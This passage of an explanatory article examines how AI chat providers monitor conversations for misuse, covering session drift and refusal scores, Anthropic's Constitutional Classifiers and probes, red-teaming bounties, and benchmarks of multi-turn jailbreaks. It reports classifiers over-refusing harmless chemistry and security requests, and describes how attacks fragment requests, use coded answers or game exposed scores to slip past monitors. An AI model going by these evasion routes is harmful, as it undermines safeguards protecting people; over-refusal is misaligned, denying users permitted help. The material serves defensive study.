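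The weights are a policy choice. Mishra and colleagues advise giving more weight to disclosure in an assistant that handles personnel records, to the refusal shift in a customer-facing assistant, and to drift in a tutoring program. Mishra's article uses the same default weights and adds a small amount when a message or reply resembles a prompt injection.

With a weighted sum, one noisy signal can't easily set off the alarm, but the default weights make the overall warning too hard to trigger. If the conversation has moved to a completely unrelated subject, with a cosine of 0, drift adds 0.175 to the score. The refusal shift adds at most 0.20. Together they stay below 0.375, so the warning can't fire without some sensitive disclosure unless the embeddings point in strongly opposite directions. It wouldn't fire if a user gradually talked the model into dangerous advice about gas stoves and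 no names or secrets came up. The refusal signal is meant to catch this, but the combined score peaked at 0.17 in the preprint's own simulated example of such pressure.

### Warning lines that do not fit the formulas

Besides the thresholds for disclosure and the combined score, Mishra and colleagues give a warning threshold of 0.35 for the refusal shift. This threshold can't work as printed, whichever version of the signal it applies to.

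If the threshold applies to the raw slope, the warning never fires once the window is full. With seven labels of 0 or 1, the decline is steepest when all the refusals are in the first half of the window, as in the example, so the raw value can't exceed 6/28, or about 0.21. The warning could fire only near the start of a chat, when there is the least evidence, and only if the software computes a slope before it has seven labels. One refusal followed by one answer, for example, gives a raw value of 1.

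If the 0.35 threshold instead applies to the rescaled signal, the warning would fire in every session with a steady rate of refusals, including chats with no refusals at all, because a flat trend has a slope of 0 and σ(0) is 0.5. With κ at 5, the warning would stop only if refusals were becoming clearly more common.

The rescaling also affects the combined score, because a flat trend adds 0.10 (0.20 × 0.5) to it in every session. Yet the preprint's simulated harmless session, which is supposed to have stable signals, averaged 0.076 and never went above 0.09. Mishra and colleagues say they set their default thresholds against those simulations, so the 0.45 threshold seems to have been set on a different scale.

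This may have happened because Mishra and colleagues changed the formula but kept the warning lines. Their April version used the same weights and lines but added up the raw signals, and the July version introduced the rescaling. By coincidence, the example session scores 0.37 under both formulas, but under the April formula drift contributes 0.21 and the refusal shift only 0.04.

All this follows from the formulas printed in the preprint, but its software may scale the signals differently. A developer could make a flat trend score 0 by replacing σ(κS₃) with 2σ(κS₃) − 1 and treating negative values as 0. The developer would then need to set new thresholds using the application's own traffic.

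The mistake is a good argument for Mishra's caution. If a developer had copied the 0.35 threshold into a rule that closes chats, the rule would have closed almost none or almost all of them. On an internal dashboard, the same error produces a notice that never appears or appears everywhere, and staff can spot and fix it before it affects customers.

### Other ways to follow a conversation

Some designs don't depend on an opening message. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two running averages of the conversation's embeddings, a fast one that weights the latest turn heavily and a slow one that changes gradually. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine between them, so it measures how sharply the conversation has recently changed direction.

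Suppose the fast average keeps half of its old value at each turn, the slow one keeps 90% (both rates are invented), and a customer switches to an unrelated subject for good. Three turns after the switch, the score is about 0.50. After twenty turns, it is below 0.03, because the slow average has caught up, whereas drift from a fixed anchor would still be 1. The score therefore soon stops treating a lasting change of subject as drift, but it would also miss an attacker who changes the subject a little at a time. On a small test set, the method did somewhat better than simpler ones, a result that Li and colleagues call promising rather than decisive.

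Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, replaces the single anchor with two lists of example sentences for sessions with coding assistants. The positive sentences describe good working habits, such as checking the live web page after an update. The negative ones describe mistakes that the user has complained about, such as assuming that an update worked because the server is running. For each new prompt, the software finds the three closest sentences in each list and subtracts the average negative similarity from the average positive one. The result falls into one of three bands:

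- Aligned: the difference is above 0.05.
- Deviation: the difference is below −0.032, or the prompt has a cosine of at least 0.538 with any single negative sentence.
- Neutral: everything else.

Only the deviation band produces an alert, which goes into the coding model's context along with the matching sentences. Users can then mark alerts as right or wrong. Each false alarm multiplies the weight of the negative sentence that triggered it by 0.7, and each confirmed alert multiplies it by 1.1. It takes nearly four confirmed alerts to offset one false alarm, so a sentence that often causes false alarms quickly loses influence. The software adopts the new weights only if they improve its results on a fixed test set by a minimum amount. Wang also found that some false alerts had a mundane cause. The software was treating automatic system messages as user prompts, and he estimates that filtering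 them out removed 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions.

An application can also count events without averaging anything. In the chatbot defence from the last section, Ahmed and colleagues measure drift as the cosine distance between the live reply and a sample reply that fits the assistant's role. A distance above 0.40, a threshold they set using 200 pairs of harmless replies, leads to escalation instead of an outright block, because legitimate replies vary. The system also alerts staff when one session sets off more than a certain number of checks within a sliding window of turns. This should catch somebody who keeps trying different attacks, but it would miss the camper with five separate $10 credits, because none of her requests sets off a check. The system sends a separate alert when the share of all sessions with at least one detection rises significantly above its usual level,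 which may reveal a campaign spread over many accounts.

The choice of what to forget matters in all these designs. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a monitor for financial assistants that carries a risk total from turn to turn. The total normally keeps 70% of its value at each new turn, so after five quiet turns only about 17% of an early warning sign is left. Once any of three specific drift checks fires, the total stops decaying. That would solve the problem of the refusal signal subsiding after seven turns, but a single false alarm would count against the customer until the session ends.

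People set all these weights and decay rates by judgement. *DeepContext* (2026) instead proposes a model that learns what to remember. The model updates an internal state at each turn and estimates risk from the whole state. Mishra and colleagues also recommend a small learned model over their own weighted sum, and they keep the sum mainly because people can see what each signal contributed to it. A learned model can pick up combinations that a sum can't represent, such as drift that matters only when disclosures are also rising. But it has to learn from labelled sessions, and their scarcity was already a reason for caution. Mishra and colleagues train theirs on synthetic conversations. How well such scores work on other conversations is a question for later.

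### What the session record holds

Besides identifiers, hashes and scores, Mishra would log message lengths and labels such as the product area. The preprint adds a timestamp and a version identifier for the policy. The worked example might leave this entry after its seventh turn:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | A random code | Connects the turns |
| Turn and time | 7, at 14:02 | Shows the order of events |
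| Message hash and length | A short code, 212 characters | Reveals repeated messages |
| Raw signals | 0.60, 0.25, 0.21 | Lets staff recompute the score |
| Combined score | 0.37 | Ranks the session for review |
| Policy version | Version 1 | Identifies the formula, weights and warning lines |
| Notice | Disclosure above 0.20 | Tells staff what to look at |

The version of the scoring formula is easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct later. Mishra and colleagues changed their formula between April and July, which halved how much a given amount of drift contributed to the score. A chart that mixed the two versions would make customers appear to drift less, even if their behavior had not changed.

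A log like this isn't enough to compute the scores. The application can't compute a cosine from a hash, so during the session it also needs the anchor's embedding and a list of the facts it has revealed about each person. It can delete both when the session ends. Reviewers also can't tell from a hash and a score of 0.37 whether a customer was collecting facts about the repairer or arranging her own delivery. If the score is used to choose which sessions people read, the application also has to keep the text, preferably in a separate store with few readers and a short retention period.

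Hashes also protect short secrets badly. If a message consists of only a Social Security number, anyone with the log could recover it by hashing all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and looking for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this.

Explaining an intervention can also leak sensitive information. Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate", a short record that tells a user or reviewer which signals led to an intervention. They want it to leave out thresholds and definitions that would help an attacker, but their sample includes the exact score, the contribution of each signal and the name of a confidential project. A reviewer may need all of these details, but the user should get a much shorter version.

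The same goes for the numbers that Mishra suggests attaching to each reply for debugging. If they reach the user's browser, an attacker can try a phrasing, read the score and adjust. Mishra does warn that people may game public weights, so he recommends spot checks and basic hard rules.

Another design question is how long a score should stay attached to a user. vLLM's *research* (2026), an open task in a popular open-source project's issue tracker, concerns a router that chooses which model answers a request. In July 2026 the router recorded session telemetry but had no cumulative risk score. The task is to add one that decays, expires and requires a minimum amount of evidence, which would rule out an alarm based on two refusal labels. The proposal excludes permanent reputation scores, and it allows totals per caller only once the router can verify who the caller is, because otherwise one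 customer could inherit another's risk. The score would also stay out of the conversation memory that the model reads, and hard authorisation and safety rules would override it.

A customer's new chat can even use the first message of an earlier chat as its anchor, if that message is still in the browser's storage. Suppose our camper asks about her tent pole on Monday, then opens a new tab on Thursday and asks about renting a kayak. With Monday's message as the anchor, the kayak question gets a raw drift of perhaps 0.9. That is above the preprint's warning line of 0.85, so staff see a notice after a single message.

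Mishra's two fixes are to store the anchor under the session's identifier and to start a new browser session after a period of inactivity. The bug is also easy to test for. If the anchor is the first message, drift at the first turn is measured between that message and itself, so it should be about 0. Any session whose drift starts much higher has the wrong anchor.

The inactivity rule has its own drawback, because a new session also resets the disclosure total. Somebody who has collected four facts about the repairer could wait for the timeout and ask for the fifth with the total back at zero. If users log in, the application can avoid this by letting the anchor expire with the chat but keeping the disclosure total on the account for a few days.

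## The case for blocking on a classifier's verdict in real time

Some developers would let software withhold a reply because of a classifier's score, before any person has checked it, when the reply could cause harm that staff can't undo later. If the shop's assistant grants a $10 credit by mistake, staff who read the log the next morning can reverse it, but if it tells a customer that a gas stove is safe inside her tent, she may light the stove that night.

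Let p be the probability that a flagged reply is harmful, H the harm it does if the user gets it, r the share of that harm that staff could still prevent after reading the log, and C the cost of withholding a harmless reply. Blocking is better than logging when

p(1 − r)H > (1 − p)C

For the credit, r is close to 1, so the left side is close to zero and logging is enough. For the stove, r is close to 0 and H is somebody's life, so blocking makes sense even if most flags are wrong.

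Taken alone, this argument would justify refusing nearly everything if H were large enough. Its defenders also need to show that a classifier can stop most harmful replies while blocking few harmless ones. Anthropic makes the clearest case for this in its work on Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From a written policy to a classifier

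The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, turned it into a classifier in six steps:

1. They listed forbidden subjects, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training generated requests on these subjects, with harmful and harmless replies.
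3. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped into the data.
4. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards).
5. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
6. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained it further, on all this material and a large pool of harmless text.

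The list of permitted subjects reduces mistaken refusals because it gives the classifier examples of what to allow as well as what to block. The camping shop could forbid advice on burning fuel inside a tent and permit advice on cooking outdoors. If a new danger came up, the shop could add it to the list of forbidden subjects and generate new examples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. After each token the model wrote, the reply classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold.

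A user could still see the start of a harmful reply before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and cut each one where the reply classifier would have stopped it. 117 of the shortened replies were still harmful, according to a judge model. The surrounding software can also fail. During one test, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a successful attack on the classifier itself.

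### Scoring the reply in context

The reply classifier scored replies without the question, so it could miss those that were harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, that's fine if you leave the flap open" is harmless unless the customer has just asked about a gas stove. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the prompt.

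They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, using the whole conversation as context. Earlier turns therefore count as evidence, as in a session score, but the verdict applies to a single reply and the system refuses a single query. This version used about 50% more compute than the old pair because it scored replies with a larger model.

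### A cheap screen before the verdict

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. In their next version, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about one-third the size in front of the larger one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic, went to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

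The final version uses a linear probe as the screen. As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a harm score at each token. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

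One odd token could set off such a probe, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in the live system. Some harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points the probe scored highest for harm.

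Each query goes through these steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply goes to the user without further checks.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scores the exchange too.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses only if the result passes the refusal threshold.

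The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

where each z is a logit, a number that is positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose a chemistry teacher's question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a refusal threshold of 0 she gets her answer. (The scores and the threshold are invented.)

In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. If the probe could refuse on its own at the same threshold, it would refuse about 110 times as many. Because it only escalates, a false alarm leads to extra computation rather than an automatic refusal, so a rather unreliable signal can safely feed into a hard action.

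The probe's misses are more serious, because an exchange it passes gets no second check. A low threshold reduces them. Every flag from the probe gets a review, unlike the patterns' confident verdicts in the detector that Felicia and colleagues tested.

### Refusals on live traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested their deployable version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation for the 2026 system at roughly 1%. It describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system.

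Both descriptions are too generous, because the 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes any correct refusals. If at least 99% of queries are harmless, 50 refusals in 100,000 queries means a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05%. But precision can't be calculated from the flag rate, because anywhere from none to all of the 50 refused queries could be requests for help with weapons.

The 87% drop is calculated from two figures that measure different things. The 2025 figure, 0.38%, is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, as a share of conversations. The 2026 figure, 0.05%, is the total share of queries that the system would have refused. If conversations averaged ten queries and each refusal fell in a different conversation, 0.05% of queries would be 0.5% of conversations, which is higher than the 2025 figure.

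Cunningham and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because they also measured their own implementation of the older design:

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate message and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
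| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third overall, although the final system refuses slightly more than the version before it. Cost improved much more. The 0.05% figure also comes from a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them.

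Even so, 0.05% is a low rate for a check that covers everybody. The refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users, and a chemistry student could get far more of them than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

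### How hard the system is to break

The vulnerabilities in the table come from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. Anthropic gave participants eight questions about weapons and paid up to $35,000 for a successful attack. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants found one such vulnerability in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming the final system.

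The rates depend on very few events. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, we would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence of improvement is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a subject) for the third system in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

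The 2026 results are still an advance on the 2025 ones, because one system had both a low refusal rate on live traffic and a good result against human attackers. The first system to go through long human red-teaming refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added few refusals, but they tested its resistance only with automated attacks. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

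This evidence doesn't quite match the argument about a single irreversible answer. An attack that gets full answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with earlier classifiers, in which 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question. Only four got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. That is a good result if an attacker needs all eight answers, but not if one is enough.

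Anthropic chose this measure because it expects a non-expert who wants to build such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues illustrate how imperfect blocking can still help against a project that long. They assume that an attacker with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers in place, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step, which leaves the chance of completing it at 95%. Otherwise the attacker gets half the detail, and the chance of completing the step falls to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

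For a project with one step, the classifiers only reduce the chance of success from 95% to 77%. For ten steps, they reduce it from about 60% to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues say the model is only illustrative, and real steps are not independent, but it shows that the case for these classifiers depends on projects having many steps. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

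If an attacker's project is long, however, a log may still come in time, since a provider that detects the attacker in the first week can close the account before the work is finished. Anthropic both blocks in real time and runs stronger classifiers afterward, when they don't have to keep up with a live reply, to look for jailbreaks that got through. Blocking is still useful because it makes each answer harder to get, even if the attacker opens another account.

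The stove question is different because the customer isn't attacking anything. She asks in plain words and needs only one answer. The important figure is the share of plain stove questions that the classifier catches, and we can infer little about that from the results on weapons, which also come from the company that built the system.

### Real-time safeguards in 2026

Anthropic has since extended real-time blocking beyond weapons. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5, released in July, use the same two-stage design, in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained classifier. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists five subjects that trigger Claude Fable 5's classifiers: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on a model's output) and work on cutting-edge AI. Refusal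 is one of the configurable responses to a trigger.

The number of refusals depends on the policy as well as the classifier. Opus 5's safeguards let it look for security flaws in source code, which programmers do routinely, but still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers do it more often. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic says the classifiers trigger 85% less often than before. A developer could get a drop like that by permitting more kinds of requests, without making the classifier more accurate.

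Anthropic also varies the policy by user. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, an arrangement the company had already used for earlier models of this class. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits on subjects such as biology. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model is more capable, and it accepts that they will block some harmless work. In the inequality above, a higher H justifies acting on a lower p, and vetting keeps C down for the specialists whom a mistaken refusal would hurt most.

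OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 systems, in which a fast classifier picks out messages on a dangerous subject, such as biology, and one that uses more compute then examines them. Filtering by subject would escalate many harmless messages, such as biology homework, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the company's Astra model has reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires robust safeguards against malicious users.

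### Whether a small developer can copy this

The obvious objection is that a camping shop has neither Anthropic's traffic nor its staff. Mishra's warning that labelled sessions are scarce seems to apply fully to such a shop.

A small developer can copy how Anthropic trained these classifiers and set their thresholds. Models generated most of the harmful examples from the written policy, so training didn't require a large archive of labelled attacks from real users. Sharma and colleagues took the harmless pool from contractors rather than from live traffic. They then capped the false-positive rate on public datasets and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps.

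Most commercial models would refuse to write many of the harmful examples, although this is less of a problem for bad advice about stoves than for weapons. A probe needs the model's activations, so it is only practical for developers who run an open model themselves. The shop could use a small classifier as the screen instead.

It could also skip the training and prompt a general model with its policy. Sharma and colleagues tried this in three ways with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each added more refusals and cost more than the trained classifiers did. A prompted model may still be good enough as the second stage, where it would handle only a small part of the traffic.

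Measuring false positives doesn't take much traffic. If a check flags none of 6,000 harmless messages, the shop can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 0.05%. Collecting that many messages takes a month at 200 a day, and staff only have to read the ones the check flags. If some of those are harmless, the shop can use them to make a first estimate of the rate.

The detection rate is a bigger problem because real customers may ask about stoves in tents only a few times a year, so the shop would have to write its own test questions. If the check caught 190 out of 200, the detection rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. That interval applies only to the kinds of questions the staff thought of. They may not have thought of a customer who asks how to "take the chill off" before bed and mentions a stove only after the assistant suggests one.

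## Do session scores find what per-message checks miss?

A customer may ask how to "take the chill off" and mention a stove three messages later without ever writing a message that looks dangerous. Session telemetry is meant to catch such cases, which per-message checks miss, by scoring the whole conversation. A fair test needs harmful sessions, harmless sessions that resemble them, and a good per-message check for comparison. Most published tests lack either the similar harmless sessions or the good per-message check.

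### Why harmless sessions have to match

Mishra and colleagues tested their scores on CoSafe, a public set of conversations. Of the 1,800 they used, 750 escalate gradually toward a harmful request and 1,050 form the comparison group. The weighted sum of drift, disclosure and refusal shift separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999. But every escalating conversation has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so counting the turns gives an AUROC of 1.0.

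The drift score effectively counted turns too. It compares the conversation with its opening, so it starts near zero and can't rise in a one-turn conversation. Many of the comparison conversations were themselves direct requests for harmful content. GPT-4o-mini, a general model used to check the full transcripts for harm, reached only 0.659, probably because both groups contained harmful content.

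A useless check can seem to detect attacks in a test where the attack sessions are longer than the benign ones. If it fires at random on 2% of turns, it flags about 13% of seven-turn sessions but only 8% of four-turn ones.

Mishra and colleagues then replaced the comparison group with 132 ordinary three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, meaning that the ordinary chat scored higher than the attack in about 92% of pairs. Staff who used this score to choose sessions for review would have read the ordinary chats first.

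### Eight turns on the same topics

To remove the length problem, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 synthetic conversations with eight user turns each. Half are harmful, and each harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. The harmful conversations are split equally among fragmentation (asking for a prohibited procedure in pieces), conditioning (wearing down refusals) and aggregation (gathering harmless facts that together identify somebody).

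The researchers used 720 sessions for training, 240 for setting thresholds and 240 for testing. Each session's score was its highest at any turn. They set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful sessions among the threshold-setting sessions, then counted how many of the 120 harmless test sessions exceeded it. The table gives AUROC for each threat type and for the whole test set.

| Method | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation | All | Harmless sessions flagged |
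|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Drift alone | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Weighted sum without drift | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 60.8% |
| Learned model | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini on the full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum flagged 80 of the 120 harmless sessions. If 5% of the camping shop's sessions were harmful and the score performed the same there, a flagged session would have a 6.6% chance of being harmful, so staff would learn almost nothing from the flag.

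The sum did very well on two threat types and worse than chance on aggregation. Mishra and colleagues attribute the aggregation result to the software that detects names of people and places. It finds more names in the harmless sessions, which concern historical figures such as Marie Curie, than in the harmful ones, which concern invented people. This raises the harmless sessions' disclosure scores.

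Their own figures suggest that drift was the problem instead. On aggregation, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.000, which means every harmless session outscored every harmful one. Removing drift raised the sum's AUROC from 0.159 to 0.678, while removing disclosure lowered it to 0.000, so the disclosure signal was helping despite the names. Perhaps a chat about Curie moves from her childhood to radium to her Nobel Prizes, while someone trying to collect facts about one person keeps asking similar questions.

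Drift doesn't seem to explain the 0.083 on ordinary chats, although Mishra and colleagues blame it because people change the subject in ordinary conversation. In a later test with the same 750 attacks and 222 ordinary chats, drift alone reached 0.616, while the weighted sum reached 0.063. Something else must have lowered the weighted sum's result, most likely the disclosure signal, since long, harmless replies mention many names. A developer can't fix the score by dropping one signal, because different signals fail on different traffic.

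The refusal shift is harder to judge. Removing it from the sum made no difference on CRA-Bench. But on a larger version with five threat types, a search for the best weights increased the refusal shift's weight from the default 20% to 95% and set drift's to zero, which raised the AUROC from 0.523 to 0.784.

This result depends on scripted conversations in which refusals probably use predictable phrases. The keyword measure's 11.5% agreement with Llama Guard 3 doesn't show how well the measure detects real refusals, because Llama Guard 3 was labelling unsafe text, not refusals.

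### What the learned model learned

The learned model in the table is a small recurrent network, with about 52,000 parameters, that carries information from one turn to the next. At each turn it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the reply's length, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, the probability of a refusal and a moderation score from any existing per-message filter. It wrongly flagged one of the 120 harmless sessions.

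The model may partly have been recognising sentences. CRA-Bench generates messages from templates, and one user message appears 200 times. Mishra and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each template in eight ways, which raised the number of different user messages from 1,197 to 3,359. When they repeated the experiment, the model's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829. It flagged 42.5% of harmless sessions, and on fragmentation it scored 0.417, below chance.

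They also trained a version with a penalty for encoding a session's threat type, which pushes the network toward patterns that the threat types share. This version scored 0.919 both before and after the rewriting, and afterward it flagged 17.5% of harmless sessions. So some of the information remains after the wording changes, but much less than you would expect from the original score of 0.993.

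In a harder test, Mishra and colleagues left one threat type out of training. On the original benchmark, models trained on two of the three types scored 1.000 on the omitted type when it was conditioning, 0.447 when it was fragmentation and 0.000 when it was aggregation. They then added two more types: persona priming, in which the user first gets the assistant to play an unrestricted character, and context stuffing, in which long harmless messages surround a harmful one. Training on four of the five types raised the average score on the omitted type to 0.628, but fragmentation and aggregation stayed below 0.5.

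Mishra and colleagues accept that this rules out a general-purpose guardrail. That's a serious problem for a small shop, which can't list every kind of misuse in advance. If the score performs worse than chance on a new kind of attack, those sessions would end up near the bottom of the review queue, and staff would be less likely to find them than if they picked sessions at random.

The result on conditioning is more encouraging, since the model detected it without any examples, apparently because refusals become rarer whatever the user is asking for. Of the three signals, the refusal trend is therefore the most likely to work on new subjects, if something better than a keyword list detects the refusals.

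The model also separated 750 CoSafe attacks from 222 ordinary chats well, with an AUROC of 0.919, although it had trained only on synthetic sessions and Mishra and colleagues describe these attacks as human-written. But at the threshold from its training benchmark, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks. The attacks and chats had the same number of turns but came from different collections and covered different topics, so the model could have been telling the collections apart as well as detecting escalation.

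### Models that read the whole transcript

Models given the full transcript did much better than the weighted sum on the synthetic sessions. Besides GPT-4o-mini, two safety classifiers were tested on the five-type version without training on it. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard, a small open model, scored 0.992. On the CoSafe attacks and ordinary chats, Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

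The last figure conflicts with another result from Mishra and colleagues, who report that Qwen3Guard flagged every ordinary chat at the threshold that caught 90% of attacks. The missed 10% of attacks would then score below every ordinary chat, which limits the AUROC to 0.90. At least one of the two figures must be wrong or describe a different threshold.

These results support part of the case for telemetry. They show that a reader of the whole session can find the harm, but not that drift, disclosure and refusal shift are a good way to find it.

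Mishra and colleagues treat GPT-4o-mini as an upper bound that costs too much to deploy, but they estimate its cost at about $0.0003 a session, or $300 for a million sessions. Running it on the transcript after each of eight turns would cost at most eight times as much. A delay of one to three seconds is a problem if the application holds back the reply until the score arrives, but not if it only logs the score afterward. Sending transcripts to another company raises a privacy problem, which a model on the developer's own server would avoid.

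Speed isn't a clear reason to prefer the signals either. In the timing test, Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to process an eight-turn transcript, while the three signals took 73 milliseconds for one turn of a chat that long. The learned model adds a fraction of a millisecond, but it can't run until the signals have been computed. The signals' remaining advantage is that staff can see which one rose.

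### The comparison with single messages

None of this shows that a message filter would have missed the harmful sessions. Mishra and colleagues define accumulation as harm in which every turn looks low-risk, but they didn't run a harm classifier on each message separately. Their "turn-only" baseline is the highest drift score, which doesn't measure harm.

An ordinary filter may easily catch some of their sessions. In their worked template for fragmentation, the last message asks the assistant to put the pieces together. In context stuffing, one message contains the harmful request. A filter that reads each message alone would check that message without the padding, so the padding might distort a drift score without affecting the filter.

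Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 496 conversations. They reached an AUROC of 0.656 (95% confidence interval 0.562 to 0.737) using only the embedding of the last turn, and 0.730 (0.647 to 0.810) using their fast and slow averages of the conversation. The intervals overlap considerably. A window of three turns did slightly worse than the last turn alone, at 0.636, so adding history doesn't automatically help. The last turn is also a weak baseline, since an application would normally check every message and act on the worst.

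*DeepContext* has the best evidence so far that memory helps. Its model reads each user message with a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, which gives more weight to words that tend to matter in attacks. The result is an embedding of the message. A recurrent network then updates its record of the conversation:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old record, a list of 2,048 numbers, and cₜ is a proposed new record that the network computes from the message and the old record. The gate zₜ has a value between 0 and 1 for each number. Where the gate is 0.1, the number keeps 90% of its old value.

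Unlike a running average with fixed weights, this network computes a new gate value for each number in its record at every turn. It can learn to leave the record almost unchanged during small talk and to update it sharply when the user returns to a refused request. The final classifier receives both the record and the embedding of the latest message, so a blatant attack reaches it directly even if the rest of the conversation was harmless.

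The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. The recurrent model caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its flags were correct, which implies it flagged about 28 harmless conversations (3.5%). Granite Guardian, a much larger safety model from IBM, caught 57% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless conversations. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught 60% and flagged about 5%.

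Longer context did not help the general models in this test. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.65 when it read the last five turns and 0.58 with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 and 0.42. Every CRA-Bench session has eight scripted turns, while the attacks in this test ran to as many as 49 turns, and people wrote some of them. A full transcript may therefore not give the near-perfect results from CRA-Bench in applications where customers have long chats.

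There are several reasons to discount the lead reported in *DeepContext*. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so length could explain some of the lead. The topics weren't matched either, since many of the harmless conversations were routine instructions or calls to software tools. The researchers work for Highflame, the company that built the model, and they trained it on other samples from three of the ten collections in the test.

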